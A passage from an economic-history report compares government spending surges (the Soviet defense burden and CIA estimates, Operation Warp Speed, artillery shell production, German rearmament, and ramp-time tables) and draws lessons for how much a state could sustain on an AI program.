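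Prices were the weak point of the CIA's estimates, because the agency knew few of the prices that the Soviet military paid. For about 40% of total spending, it estimated what a weapon would cost to make in the United States and converted the dollars into rubles. The conversion rates came from samples of a few military goods and some similar civilian ones. For example, if Soviet factories made 1,000 tanks that would cost $500,000 each in the United States, and the sample suggested a rate of 0.4 rubles to the dollar, the CIA would estimate their total cost at 200 million rubles. If better price data raised the rate to 0.7, the estimate would rise to 350 million.

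In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defense spending in 1975 from 34 billion rubles to between 55 and 60 billion, an increase of 62% to 76%. A year earlier the agency had written that it was probably not underestimating spending by more than 20%. About 90% of the increase came from a new understanding of prices and costs, and very little from finding larger programs. The estimated size of the Soviet forces and the cost of reproducing them in dollars barely changed. Soviet industry was using far more resources to make the same weapons than the CIA had thought.

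Firth and Noren both defended the method after the Cold War, but Noren acknowledges that it missed another change. Weapons purchases stopped growing in about 1975, but the CIA kept reporting until 1983 that total defense spending was rising by 4% to 5% a year. Even then, the CIA estimated that weapons purchases grew about 1% a year in the early 1980s, while the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 3% to 4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. The defense burden did not fall during the plateau, because the rest of the economy was slowing too.

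### Why rubles and dollars give different shares

The CIA's old estimates put Soviet defense spending in 1973 at 7% of GNP in rubles and 10% in dollars. Soviet conscripts earned very little, so the armed forces looked cheap at Soviet prices. Manpower was 25% of defense spending in rubles but would have been 45% in dollars, at American rates of pay. Food and consumer goods were costly in rubles because Soviet farms and light industry were inefficient, so their share of the economy shrank when analysts repriced them in dollars.

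In *The Many Burdens of Defense in the Soviet Union*, the CIA economist Rush Greenslade argued that the dollar share was the wrong measure of burden. Halving Soviet defense spending would have released about $30 billion of resources at American prices, enough to raise consumption by more than 11%. But Soviet farms and factories would have had to turn those resources into consumer goods, and at their level of efficiency the gain would have been less than 6%.

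Ruble prices were also flawed. Officials set them, and labor and materials did not move freely to where they were worth most, so a ruble spent on defense did not correspond to a ruble of anything else. Greenslade gives the example of Khrushchev's 1955 cut in the armed forces. Khrushchev sent an equivalent number of people to farm new land, and the country gained far more output than it had saved on defense. Another use of the same people would have produced a different gain, so the size of the defense burden depended on which alternative it was compared with.

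Some observers in the 1970s argued that the Soviet defense burden should be about twice the American one, because the Soviet Union had about half the output of the United States and armed forces that cost at least as much. The CIA rejected this argument in 1975 because it mixed dollar and ruble prices. Ten years later, the agency's own figures were 14% of output for the Soviet Union and 7% for the United States.

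### The critics

Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, collected the rival estimates for 1980:

| Source | Billion rubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, high | 107 | 17.3% |
| William Lee, high | 106 | 17.1% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, low | 96 | 15.5% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| William Lee, low | 93 | 15.0% |
| Dmitri Steinberg | 81 | 13.1% |
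| Soviet budget, as disclosed in 1989 | 49 | 7.9% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 49 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget, as published at the time | 17 | 2.8% |

William Lee, a former CIA employee, and the economist Steven Rosefielde were the harshest of the critics who thought the CIA's figures were too low. They said the agency mistook improvements in Soviet weapons for inflation and so missed much of the real growth in Soviet arms. They also distrusted the 1976 revision. The CIA raised its estimate after a far higher figure, 50 billion rubles for 1970, reached the West, but maintained that it would have raised it anyway. Despite the dispute, Lee's range for 1980 includes the CIA's number.

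Lee used published Soviet statistics to subtract what civilian users appeared to have received from the machinery industry's total output, and treated the remainder as weapons. Small percentage errors in either figure become much larger ones in the remainder. If machinery output is 200 billion rubles and civilian deliveries are 150 billion, the remainder is 50 billion, and a 5% error in output changes it by 10 billion, or 20%. But the approach was sound enough to worry Soviet officials. Harrison cites a 1937 archival document in which they discussed the danger that outsiders could use the same subtraction to discover how many weapons the country was buying.

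By contrast, the economist Franklyn Holzman argued that the CIA's dollar comparisons exaggerated the Soviet effort, because an army that chose its mix of soldiers and equipment based on Soviet prices will always look expensive when valued at American prices. The Stockholm institute's estimate was about half the CIA's and almost exactly matches what the Soviet government later disclosed for 1980.

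Subsidies can explain most of the gap between that disclosure and the CIA's estimate. Soviet weapons makers and their suppliers received large payments from civilian budgets, which kept weapons prices down. Steinberg, an émigré economist who consulted Soviet officials in 1990 and 1991, estimated that weapons the military bought for 34.2 billion rubles in 1988 had actually cost 78.9 billion. Adding the missing 44.7 billion to Gorbachev's figure for 1989 gives about 122 billion rubles, or 13% of GNP. This rough sum combines two years, but it is much closer to the CIA's estimate than to Gorbachev's figure. Steinberg's estimate also suggests that the CIA was wrong when it wrote in 1975 that the Soviet Union no longer subsidized military production.

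### What the archives added

Harrison's article for the Hoover Institution uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet defense industry manager, to show how officials arrived at the number that Gorbachev announced. In April 1987 Oleg Beliakov, the party secretary for the defense industry, proposed the "artificial formulation of a figure" suitable for publication. The figure had to include the 20 billion rubles already admitted and compare respectably with Western figures as a share of GNP. The number Gorbachev disclosed two years later met both conditions.

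The chief of the general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, opposed disclosing military spending because the true figure would look too small. He argued that nobody would believe such a powerful military cost so little, and that foreign buyers of Soviet weapons would learn how cheaply they were made. He also thought rumors of huge military spending were useful because they gave people a reason for their low standard of living. Harrison puts the final figure at about three-fifths of true spending. Soviet leaders may not have known the full amount themselves. Gorbachev recalled that only two or three people had access to the numbers, and nobody had fully counted the subsidies.

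One other document suggests a much heavier burden. In 1991 or 1992 the economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy of what appeared to be a secret report from January 1981, signed by a party official named Konoplev. The report puts 1980 defense spending at 166 billion rubles. After removing items such as construction and pensions, Harrison gets 22% of GNP at official prices and about 25% after adjusting for indirect taxes. That would be close to Germany's share in 1939.

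Harrison is not sure that the report is genuine. He scored it 21 out of 40 on tests of authenticity, about what chance would give, with no points for agreement with other sources. Its figures are also suspiciously neat, with maintenance of the forces at exactly 40% of the five-year total and weapons at exactly 25%, which is unlikely in real accounts. Without better support, the report is too weak to replace the estimates of 13% to 17%.

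### How the state sustained it

The Soviet state budgeted for defense and investment first, and households got what was left. In 1962, for example, after a rapid increase in military spending, the government raised meat prices by 30%, postponed income tax cuts and reduced housing construction. The CIA estimated that consumption per person in 1983 was a third of the American level. Voters could not oppose these choices, and conscription let the army pay soldiers far less than a civilian employer would have had to.

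Military plants also had priority for materials and labor, because money alone did not guarantee supplies in an economy with constant shortages. They had first claim on the best scientists and engineers, and the state increased the number with graduate degrees from 54,000 in 1950 to 298,000 in 1972. The state also kept weapons factories and their workers in place when orders were low, which made the next buildup easier.

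Military customers could refuse bad work, and officers stationed in the factories inspected each product before accepting it. Civilian buyers generally had to take what they were given. Greenslade considered this demanding supervision the main reason military industry developed new products so much better than civilian industry did.

As a result, the military took a far larger share of advanced goods than of output as a whole. These are the CIA's estimates for about 1970:

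| Product or industry | Share going to defense |
|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | 90% |
| Aircraft and shipbuilding | 75% |
| Electronics | 60% |
| Communications equipment | 50% |
| Numerically controlled machine tools | 35% |

In the mid-1980s, Soviet weapons purchases were no more than 7% of GNP but used more than a quarter of all machinery. Civilian factories needed the same machine tools, electronics and high-quality metals to modernize.

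Giving defense plants priority worked because most of the economy did not have it. The CIA noted in 1975 that a tank plant could switch efficiently to making tractors if it kept its privileges, but that the state could extend those privileges to only a few areas before they became meaningless. Khrushchev tried to expand the chemical industry in a similar way, and Greenslade judged the results mediocre. The Manhattan Project had also depended on having priority that most other American projects lacked.

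### Research and space

The CIA estimated that research, development and testing took about a fifth of Soviet defense spending between 1965 and 1984. With defense at 13% to 14% of GNP, that comes to a little under 3% of GNP a year. Greenslade put the military's share of all Soviet research and development at about three-quarters. The figures disclosed in 1989 also put research at nearly a fifth of the defense budget, but that budget was smaller than the CIA's estimate, so research comes to only about 1.5% of GNP. The CIA trusted the research part of its estimate least, so the evidence doesn't support a range much narrower than 1.5% to 3%.

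The cost of the space program is even less clear. The defense totals included military satellites, but the Ministry of Defense also ran space programs that a civilian agency would run in the United States. The CIA counted those programs under a broader definition of defense, which also added internal security troops, some civil defense and strategic stockpiles. In 1977 these additions came to about 5 billion rubles, or roughly 1% of GNP, so the civilian side of the space program must have cost less than that.

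### Did the burden cause the decline?

Soviet growth slowed from the 1960s onward, and the country had broken up by the end of 1991. Most of the economic evidence suggests that defense played a smaller part than in the popular account, in which American military spending bankrupted the Soviet Union.

In its 1975 report the CIA simulated a Soviet Union that had held defense to 6% of GNP from 1951 to 1971 and used the freed soldiers and machinery mainly in industry and construction. In the simulation, GNP grew by 6.4% a year instead of 6.1% and was 5.5% larger by the end. The accumulated gain was 477 billion rubles, more than a year's output. Because the simulation relied on the old, low estimates of defense spending, it probably shifted too few resources out of defense. But it also assumed that civilian managers would use the freed resources as well as the rest of industry used its own. Greenslade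 doubted this and thought the deeper problem was a bureaucracy that wasted whatever it received.

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. They found some evidence that defense spending "modestly contributed" to this poor growth. Their main explanation was that the Soviet economy was bad at replacing workers with machines, so each addition to its stock of machinery raised output by less than the one before. Japan and South Korea also relied on heavy investment but avoided such a steep drop in returns.

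Economists measure this ability with the elasticity of substitution. If it equals 1, a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of machinery leads employers to use 10% more machinery per worker. The CIA's simulation used an estimate of 0.37 for the Soviet Union, which implies an increase of less than 4%. A low elasticity limits what the country could have gained by moving money from weapons to factories, since there would soon have been too few workers to run the extra machinery. But it could also make defense spending more harmful over time. If the country must invest an ever larger share of output to keep growing, a fixed defense share leaves less and less for consumers.

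Harrison doubts that a steady defense burden can explain a slowdown. If defense displaces consumption, people are poorer but the economy can grow as fast as before. If it displaces investment, growth should slow for a while and then recover. According to the CIA's later estimates, the defense share hardly changed after 1960, so something else must have been getting worse. The timing of the collapse is also hard to reconcile with the idea that defense spending bankrupted the Soviet Union, because Gorbachev was already cutting military spending when output began to fall in 1990. None of the officials in Kataev's papers described the burden as crushing.

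Noren blames the Soviet collapse mostly on factors other than defense, including half-finished reforms that destroyed central control before markets could replace it, falling energy prices, and the republics' refusal to fund the central budget. In his account, slow growth pushed leaders to restrain defense spending at least as much as defense spending slowed growth. Even if defense spending did not bring down the state, thirty years of it at 14% of GNP made Soviet citizens much poorer than they needed to be.

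### What a state could sustain for AI

The 14% is a poor guide to a long AI program because it covered an entire military, including millions of badly paid conscripts. Spending on research and development is a closer match. It ran at 1.5% to 3% of GNP for two decades, which is good evidence that a state can sustain a technological race at that level. The upper end is similar to what American companies now invest in data centers. A government that controls allocation could also reserve a share of chips, electricity and engineers for AI that is far larger than AI's share of GDP, as the Soviet military did with integrated circuits.

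The reserved output was still not competitive. Noren cites a 1986 CIA finding that the Soviet Union was eight or nine years behind in advanced integrated circuits, and might have been 18 or 19 years behind without Western equipment, much of it acquired illegally. A state cut off from the best chip factories could spend heavily on AI for decades and still trail a rival that spent a smaller share of its economic output.

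Outsiders might also misjudge the economic burden of an AI program. In 1976 the CIA nearly doubled its estimate of the Soviet defense burden, though its count of Soviet weapons barely changed. If a secretive government were running a large AI program, foreign analysts would probably learn the number and size of its data centers long before they knew what share of its economy it was spending on them.

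## Vaccines, artillery shells and German rearmament since 2020

All the surges described so far peaked before 1970, when manufacturing employed a much larger share of workers in rich countries than it does now. Governments have tried several smaller surges since 2020. The United States had COVID-19 vaccines within months of starting a crash program. American and European efforts to make more artillery shells have taken years and fallen well short of their targets, and Germany has struggled to spend the money it set aside for rearmament.

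### Operation Warp Speed

The American government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, according to *What Manufacturing Challenges Could Delay Vaccine Distribution?* (2021) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The health and defense departments worked with private companies to develop, make and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. The program started with about $10 billion and had about $18 billion by October, less than 0.1% of GDP. Regulators authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 11, just under seven months after the announcement, and Moderna's a week later.

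A good deal of the work came before those seven months. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years, and Moderna began testing its vaccine in people in March 2020, before the program existed. Pfizer took no federal money for development. Under its July contract, the government would pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after regulators had authorized the vaccine. Federal money therefore contributed less to the first authorization than the dates suggest, and had more effect on how many doses were ready soon afterward.

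Normally a company waits for trial results before it sets up large-scale production, because most candidate vaccines fail. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that companies in the program overlapped trial phases and began large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running. Suppose the final trials and the factory preparation each take six months. Running them together instead of in sequence delivers the first large batches after six months rather than a year. If preparing the factory costs $500 million and the vaccine has an even chance of failing, the expected waste is $250 million. Few companies would risk that much just to start selling six months sooner. For a government facing thousands of deaths a week and a partly closed economy, that amount would be small compared with the harm from a six-month delay.

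The program also backed vaccines that used different technologies, much as the Manhattan Project paid for several ways of making bomb material. By the end of February 2021, American regulators had authorized three of its six candidates. They authorized a fourth in July 2022 and never authorized the other two.

Money did not remove every delay in manufacturing. One vaccine plant waited four to twelve weeks for chemicals and other materials that, before the pandemic, had usually arrived within a week, according to FDAnews, a trade publication summarizing GAO's findings. By December 2020 the government had used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to give priority to 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies, and Army engineers were supervising the expansion of vaccine plants. Pfizer and Moderna had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, roughly a third of what they were due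 to supply by the end of March.

### American artillery shells

The 155 mm shell is the standard ammunition for American and most European howitzers. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 a month. Ukraine was firing about 8,000 American shells a day, according to Task & Purpose, so a year of American production would have lasted three weeks.

The Army planned to produce 100,000 artillery shells a month by October 2025. Monthly output had nearly tripled to 40,000 by the summer of 2024, then stopped rising. In June 2025, Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* reported that officials still expected to reach the goal only a few months late. A few weeks later, Minadeo (2025) noted in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* that production was still at the rate the Army had announced almost a year earlier.

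The Pentagon's inspector general examined the program in July 2026, and Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the main findings. Production in March 2026 was 36,000 a month. The biggest shortfall was in the metal bodies of the shells, which four plants were supposed to make:

| Plant | Monthly goal | Monthly output, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
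| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

Each month the plants were making 10,000 more shell bodies than the Army was getting finished shells. The Canadian plant's output was exactly 10,000 a month, so the figure of 36,000 may count only shells with American-made bodies. If so, production had probably not fallen since 2025.

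The Mesquite plant cost the Army $469 million. General Dynamics won the contract in late 2022 by proposing to adapt available equipment using an unproven process. Officials knew this was risky but expected it to save time. The company was missing milestones within seven months. The plant opened in 2024. A former employee told ProPublica that workers took turns hitting one machine with a sledgehammer every night. The Army halted two of the three production lines in August 2025, after eight missed deadlines, and by March 2026 the plant had made no usable parts.

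Even if the other three plants meet their goals, the Army will reach only 71,000 shells a month without Mesquite. It now plans to get 20,000 a month from a smaller Mesquite operation, which General Dynamics will pay to finish, and another 9,000 from suppliers that should be ready by December 2028. The inspector general was not convinced that Mesquite could produce that many. According to Altair, a Polish defense publication, the United States now wants 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, a year before those suppliers are due to be ready. Production would have to almost quadruple in 21 months, when it previously took more than two years to triple.

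Explosives and propellants, as well as metal parts, constrained shell production. In May 2024 an Army official said that explosives and propellants were slow to start up (Roaten, *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*). By October 2025 the Army's main worry was the propelling charges that launch the shell, which needed imported high-grade nitrocellulose (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Army went back to making an older type of ammunition because the newer version was late. Filling the shells with explosive was easier to expand. A new plant in Kansas can fill 12,000 shells a month at full capacity, but only if it has enough empty shell bodies (U.S. Army, *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*).

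The Army spent $4.5 billion producing these shells between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026), a reporter for *Stars and Stripes*. That is less than 0.01% of GDP a year, and the United States could easily have afforded several times as much. More money would not have made Mesquite's machines work, but it might have paid for a second new plant with proven equipment in case the first one failed.

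### European artillery shells

The European Union could make about 300,000 shells a year in 2022. In March 2023 its members promised Ukraine a million shells within twelve months, and they had delivered about half by the deadline. The European Commission aimed to raise capacity to 2 million a year by the end of 2025. Capacity is what factories could make if they had enough orders and materials, so it can be well above what they deliver.

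The German arms company Rheinmetall built one of the largest new plants, in Unterlüß in northern Germany. It began test production about 15 months after breaking ground in early 2024, according to Fiorenza's *Rheinmetall opens 155 mm artillery shell plant in Unterlüß*. At the opening in August 2025, the company's chief executive forecast 25,000 shells that year, 140,000 in 2026 and up to 350,000 a year from 2027. The last figure is about 29,000 a month, almost the same as Mesquite's goal. If the forecast holds, a large shell plant takes about three years from groundbreaking to full output when little goes wrong. Rheinmetall's planned factory in Ukraine has produced nothing in more than two and a half years and now faces closure, according to GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026).

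Some of the delay came from governments ordering late. France waited until November 12, 2026, almost five years after the invasion, to order an expansion of its main shell plant from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000 by 2029. It bought 50,000 shells at the same time, according to Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026).

In July 2026 Rheinmetall was aiming to make 1.5 million shells a year by 2030 (Rheinmetall, 2026). By late November it had lowered the plan to about 1 million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026). It cut its 2030 sales forecast at the same time, so it may be expecting fewer orders rather than trouble building factories.

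### Germany's special fund

Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion special fund for the German armed forces. Parliament created it that summer and allowed the government to borrow the money outside the normal constitutional debt limit. The payout figures below for 2022 to 2024 come from the government's answer to a parliamentary question in the Deutscher Bundestag. The 2025 figure is the planned amount in the budget law, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz über die Feststellung des Bundeshaushaltsplans für das Haushaltsjahr 2025* (2025).

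| Year | Paid out (€ billion) | Running total (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2024 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| 2025 (planned) | 24.1 | 47.1 |

The German government had committed most of the fund to contracts by the end of 2024, but had paid out only 23% of it, including interest on the borrowing. The Pentagon was somewhat faster during the Korean War buildup, paying out 29% of its new procurement money in the first two years. Much of Germany's fund was for aircraft and other complex equipment with long delivery times, so a low early payout was partly to be expected.

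In March 2025 Germany changed its constitution to exempt defense and some other security spending above 1% of GDP (about €43 billion in 2025) from the debt limit. The federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, responded in May with *Geld allein reicht nicht* ("Money alone is not enough", 2025), a report on the armed forces' organization and staffing. According to heise online's *Digitization*, the report warned that a large and sudden increase in funding tends to bring waste, and that the defense ministry's decision to put speed first could make this worse.

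Germany budgeted €62.3 billion for the defense ministry in 2025, excluding the special fund, but spent €59.5 billion, according to the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Jahresabschluss Bundeshaushalt 2025* (2026). This was still 18% more than in 2024. The finance ministry attributed the shortfall mainly to contractors, which had sized their operations for decades of low defense budgets and needed time to expand. It also cited delays in projects and in billing for finished work.

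Parliament did not pass the 2025 budget until September, which may have contributed too. The same accounts list the delay as a reason for underspending on several research programs, but not on defense. Still, a ministry with a full budget for only the last three months of the year would probably have signed some contracts later than it wanted.

By November 2026 the main contractor, Rheinmetall, was blaming the government. It cut its 2026 sales forecast to €13.2 billion because customers had been late in formally accepting artillery ammunition and Germany could not order its Boxer armored vehicles before 2027, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 183 · Rheinmetall cuts 2026 forecast to EUR 13.2 billion* (2026). Three weeks later it lowered its 2030 sales forecast from about €50 billion to between €33 billion and €37 billion, after Germany canceled a large frigate order and delayed the purchase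 of combat vehicles, Morningstar's *Arms Maker Rheinmetall Slashes Midterm Forecasts After Order Setbacks* (2026) reported. Both sides may be right, because a company will not expand without firm orders and officials can't place large orders quickly while they are still settling designs and contracts.

German defense spending has risen slowly as a share of GDP compared with the older cases. The defense ministry's budget and the special fund together came to about 1.6% of GDP in 2024 and up to 1.9% in 2025. NATO's broader definition, which includes some spending by other ministries, puts Germany at about 1.5% in 2022 and 2.4% in 2025. That increase of about 0.9 percentage points is a tenth of the US increase in the first three years of the Korean War buildup. The government planned for about 2.8% in 2026, although the delayed orders may leave the final figure lower.

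### Why the vaccines came faster

Operation Warp Speed began with vaccine candidates already in development or testing, and with companies that already made drugs on a large scale. It mainly paid for the remaining steps to be done at the same time. Shells are a much older and simpler technology, but making them requires heavy presses and explosives plants that have little civilian use, so hardly anyone had kept spare capacity after the Cold War.

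The two American programs also handled risk differently. Operation Warp Speed could lose half its vaccine candidates and still succeed, but the Army relied on one unproven plant for 30% of its shell target and had no replacement ready when that plant failed. Better planning could have avoided that part of the delay, so American industry can probably expand faster than the shell program suggests.

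Neither the shell programs nor German rearmament came close to full mobilization. Carmakers kept making cars, and companies had reason to worry that orders would stop once the war in Ukraine ended. These cases are good evidence of how slowly ordinary procurement responds to a foreign war, but much weaker evidence of what the same countries could do if they were attacked themselves.

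## How long each surge took from shock to peak

A ramp time of three or five years combines three delays with different causes. The decision lag is the time between the galvanizing shock and the government's decision to fund a large program. The authority lag runs from that decision to the peak in budget authority, and the outlay lag runs from there to the peak in outlays, with both peaks measured as shares of GDP. A government can shorten the decision lag by deciding sooner. The outlay lag depends mostly on how fast contractors can work, since the money is already available. The authority lag may arise because legislators are reluctant to vote more money or because an agency isn't ready to use it.

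| Surge and starting event | Starting share | Peak share | Decision lag | Authority lag (years) | Outlay lag (years) | Ramp time (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, from Pearl Harbor | Near 0 | 0.42% | 12 months | 1.7 (both lags) | – | 2.7 | – |
| NASA during Apollo, from Gagarin's flight | 0.14% | 0.76% | 6 weeks | 3 | 2 | 5 | 41% |
| Second World War, from the fall of France | 2.7% | 43.3% | Weeks | 4 (both lags) | – | 4 | 100% |
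| Second World War, from Pearl Harbor | 11.9% | 43.3% | Days | 3 (both lags) | – | 3 | 54% |
| Korean War rearmament, from the invasion | 4.9% | 13.8% | 3 months | 2 | 1 | 3 | 41% |
| Operation Warp Speed, from March 2020 | 0 | Under 0.1% | 2 months | 0.4 | – | – | – |
| German rearmament, from February 2022 | 1.5% | 2.4% so far | 3 days | – | – | Over 3 | 17% |
| Vietnam War, from February 1965 | 7.4% | 9.4% | – | – | – | 3 | 8% |
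| Reagan buildup, from December 1979 | 4.9% | 6.2% | – | – | – | 6 | 4% |
| After September 11, 2001 | 2.9% | 4.7% | – | – | – | 9 | 5–6% |

The two Second World War programs have a single figure for both of the later lags, because the War Department hid the bomb's funding in other Army accounts and the main series of defense budget authority starts after the war. Germany has probably not reached either peak, because its 2025 constitutional change made larger budgets possible. Warp Speed's share is based on funding, and the seven months from its announcement to the first authorized vaccine are more informative than the date of its largest payment.

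The Soviet Union has no row because its defense share stayed on a plateau for decades, so there is no ramp to time.

### Size and speed

Larger shocks brought faster increases in spending. After the fall of France, American defense spending rose by an average of 10 percentage points of GDP a year. It rose by 3 points a year during the Korean buildup, 0.7 during the Vietnam War and about 0.2 in both the Reagan and post-2001 buildups. The largest surges, in the Second World War and Korea, also peaked sooner, within three or four years, while the Reagan buildup took six years and the post-2001 buildup took nine.

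The Reagan buildup is weak evidence of what American industry could have managed. Military outlays reached 6.1% of GDP by fiscal 1983 and then barely moved until they peaked at 6.2% in 1986, according to the Congressional Research Service. Valerie Ramey's *Identifying Government Spending Shocks* (2011) found that the administration's October 1981 military spending forecasts for 1985 and 1986 were very accurate after adjusting for inflation, so the Pentagon was spending roughly to plan. A steeper plan would have been harder to pay for, because the government was also cutting taxes and the deficit had reached 6% of GDP by 1983.

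After September 11, US defense outlays rose over nine years, from about 2.9% of GDP in fiscal 2001 to about 4.7% in fiscal 2010. The increase came in stages as the United States fought in Afghanistan, invaded Iraq in 2003 and sent more troops there in 2007. The recession of 2008 and 2009 also raised the share by shrinking GDP.

A larger sample gives some support to the link between size and speed. *Defense Spending* (Balima, Bebee and colleagues, International Monetary Fund, 2026) identified 215 booms in up to 164 countries between 1946 and 2024. It counted a boom when the two-year average of defense spending rose by at least 1% of GDP, and treated the boom as over when spending fell. Wartime booms added an average of 3.4 percentage points of GDP in 2.8 years, and peacetime booms about 2 points in 2.5 years, so wartime booms were much larger but hardly longer. "Wartime" here means fighting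 on a country's own soil, which often shrinks GDP and so exaggerates the rise in military effort. By that definition, the American buildup for Korea was a peacetime boom.

Marzian and Trebesch (2025), in *How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup*, found slower buildups in a sample of 113 since 1870, excluding the world wars. The typical one took five years and raised military spending by 1.5 percentage points of GDP. Much of the difference in duration comes from their definition, which counts a buildup as over only after spending has stopped growing for two consecutive years. When Balima and colleagues applied a version of this rule to their own data, the average duration rose from under three years to almost six.

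Annual growth rates are a poor guide to which surge was fastest. NASA's rate matched the Korean buildup's, but the Korean buildup added about 24 times as many percentage points of GDP a year.

### Political and physical delay

Most of the governments in the table decided within three months of the shock. The Manhattan Project took a year from Pearl Harbor to Roosevelt's final approval, partly because nobody yet knew whether a bomb would work. But counting from the shock can leave out a long period of earlier hesitation. Nitze's group had finished its case for rearmament two months before the invasion of South Korea, and Truman had responded by looking for budget cuts.

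In the Korean case, most of the delay after the decision came from production. Pentagon budget authority had already reached 86% of its eventual peak share in fiscal 1951, two years before outlays peaked. The stretch-out added some political delay, but by then factories were far behind on their orders.

NASA's budget authority took three years to peak, and both kinds of delay contributed. In 1961 the agency was still designing the spacecraft and choosing sites, so it could not have used a budget as large as 1964's. By 1963 Congress was cutting its requests. As a share of GDP, authority peaked in fiscal 1964, a year before it peaked in dollars, and outlays peaked in fiscal 1966. In the Reagan buildup, authority peaked in fiscal 1985 and outlays a year later. Outlays therefore peaked one or two years after authority in all three cases, although the programs differed greatly in size and purpose.

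### Dating Apollo two ways

The choice of starting event can change a ramp time by more than the whole outlay lag. These are NASA's figures, counted from Sputnik and from Kennedy's speech to Congress:

| | From Sputnik, October 1957 | From Kennedy's speech, May 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lag | 3 years 8 months | 0 |
| Authority lag | 3 years | 3 years |
| Outlay lag | 2 years | 2 years |
| Ramp time, in whole years | 9 | 5 |
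| Starting share of GDP | 0.03% (fiscal 1959) | 0.14% (fiscal 1961) |
| Growth per year to the peak | 59% | 41% |

The two ramp times differ only by the time it took to decide. The five-year figure is the better guide to how fast a government can spend once it has committed, and the nine-year figure is better for how long after a first alarm spending might peak. Starting the count in 1961 also leaves out the preparation that followed Sputnik. The longer ramp has the higher growth rate only because that calculation has to start in fiscal 1959, when NASA was tiny.

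### Dating surges from expectations

Ramey's research offers a less arbitrary starting point, the moment people came to expect the spending. Ramey read *Business Week* and newspapers from 1939 to 2008 and estimated how much each quarter's news changed expected government spending. Ramey then converted the expected change into a present value, which gives later spending less weight, and divided it by the previous quarter's GDP.

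An entry in *Defense News Shocks, 1889* (Ramey 2016), a longer version of the series, shows the method. In late 1915 the Wilson administration proposed about $1 billion of extra defense spending over five years. Spread evenly at $200 million a year, that spending has a present value of $890 million at a 4% interest rate.

Because each figure covers several years of expected spending, it can be far larger than any one year's increase. These are some of the main entries since 1939:

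| Quarter | Event in or just before the quarter | Change in expected spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940, second | Fall of France | 32% |
| 1941, fourth | Attacks on American ships; Pearl Harbor | 75% |
| 1950, third | Invasion of South Korea | 63% |
| 1950, fourth | China enters the Korean War | 41% |
| 1957, fourth | Sputnik | 2% |
| 1961, second | Decision to go to the Moon | 6% |
| 1980, first | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | 6% |
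| 2001, third | September 11 attacks | 1% |
| 2007, fourth | Wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continue | 5% |

Expectations changed much faster than spending did. In June 1950, before the invasion of South Korea, *Business Week* expected defense spending to stay at about $15 billion a year. By August it had correctly forecast the rise through fiscal 1952, and by September through fiscal 1954. Standard statistical methods, which look for unexpected jumps in the spending data, do not place the shock until the first quarter of 1951. Ramey found this kind of timing error more generally, as her war dates helped predict the shocks these methods identified, but not the other way around.

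In the series, some buildups also begin before the event or president usually associated with them. Estimates of future defense spending were already rising sharply in the fall of 1941, before Pearl Harbor, because German submarines were sinking American ships. More than two-thirds of the expected increase in the Reagan buildup appears in early 1980, a year before he took office.

On average, government spending peaked six quarters after the news and returned to normal after four years. The Korean buildup took twice as long to peak, and spending in the Second World War peaked in 1944, four years after the fall of France. One reason for the longer ramps is that large wars bring repeated news. Expected spending rose sharply in 1940, 1941 and 1942, and again in early 1943. Six quarters after the last of these rises was mid-1944, the peak year. A long ramp may therefore consist of several shorter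 ones, each starting when the government raises its goals. Apollo does not fit this pattern. Most of its news came in the second quarter of 1961, but NASA's outlays took more than four years to peak, probably because so much had to be designed and tested first.

The six-quarter average is only a rough guide, because Ramey had to make many judgment calls where forecasts conflicted and the result depends heavily on two wars. The news series explains 55% of the variation in defense spending growth in data from 1947 to 2008, but only 8% when the data start in 1955, after the Korean War. Ben Zeev and Pappa (2017) identified defense news differently, by looking for shocks that best explained defense spending over the next five years but were unrelated to current spending. Their shocks were correlated with Ramey's, which gives some support to the dates, but the sample of large wars is still small.

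### Shocks without surges

The comparison table includes only cases in which spending rose. The larger samples have the same limitation, since they start from spending increases and trace their causes. Neither the table nor the samples can show how often an alarming event leads to a surge, and an average decision lag based on them would be too short because it would leave out governments that never decided to spend.

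After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Ramey's series records a small fall in expected defense spending, equal to 0.75% of GDP, in the last quarter of that year. Sputnik had not yet led to a surge by 1960 either. NASA was still spending less than 0.1% of GDP, and defense spending had fallen as a share of GDP since 1957.

In August 1964 the Johnson administration reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Congress authorized force in Vietnam. According to Ramey, forecasts of higher defense spending began only in February 1965, after an attack on an American barracks and Johnson's order for air strikes.

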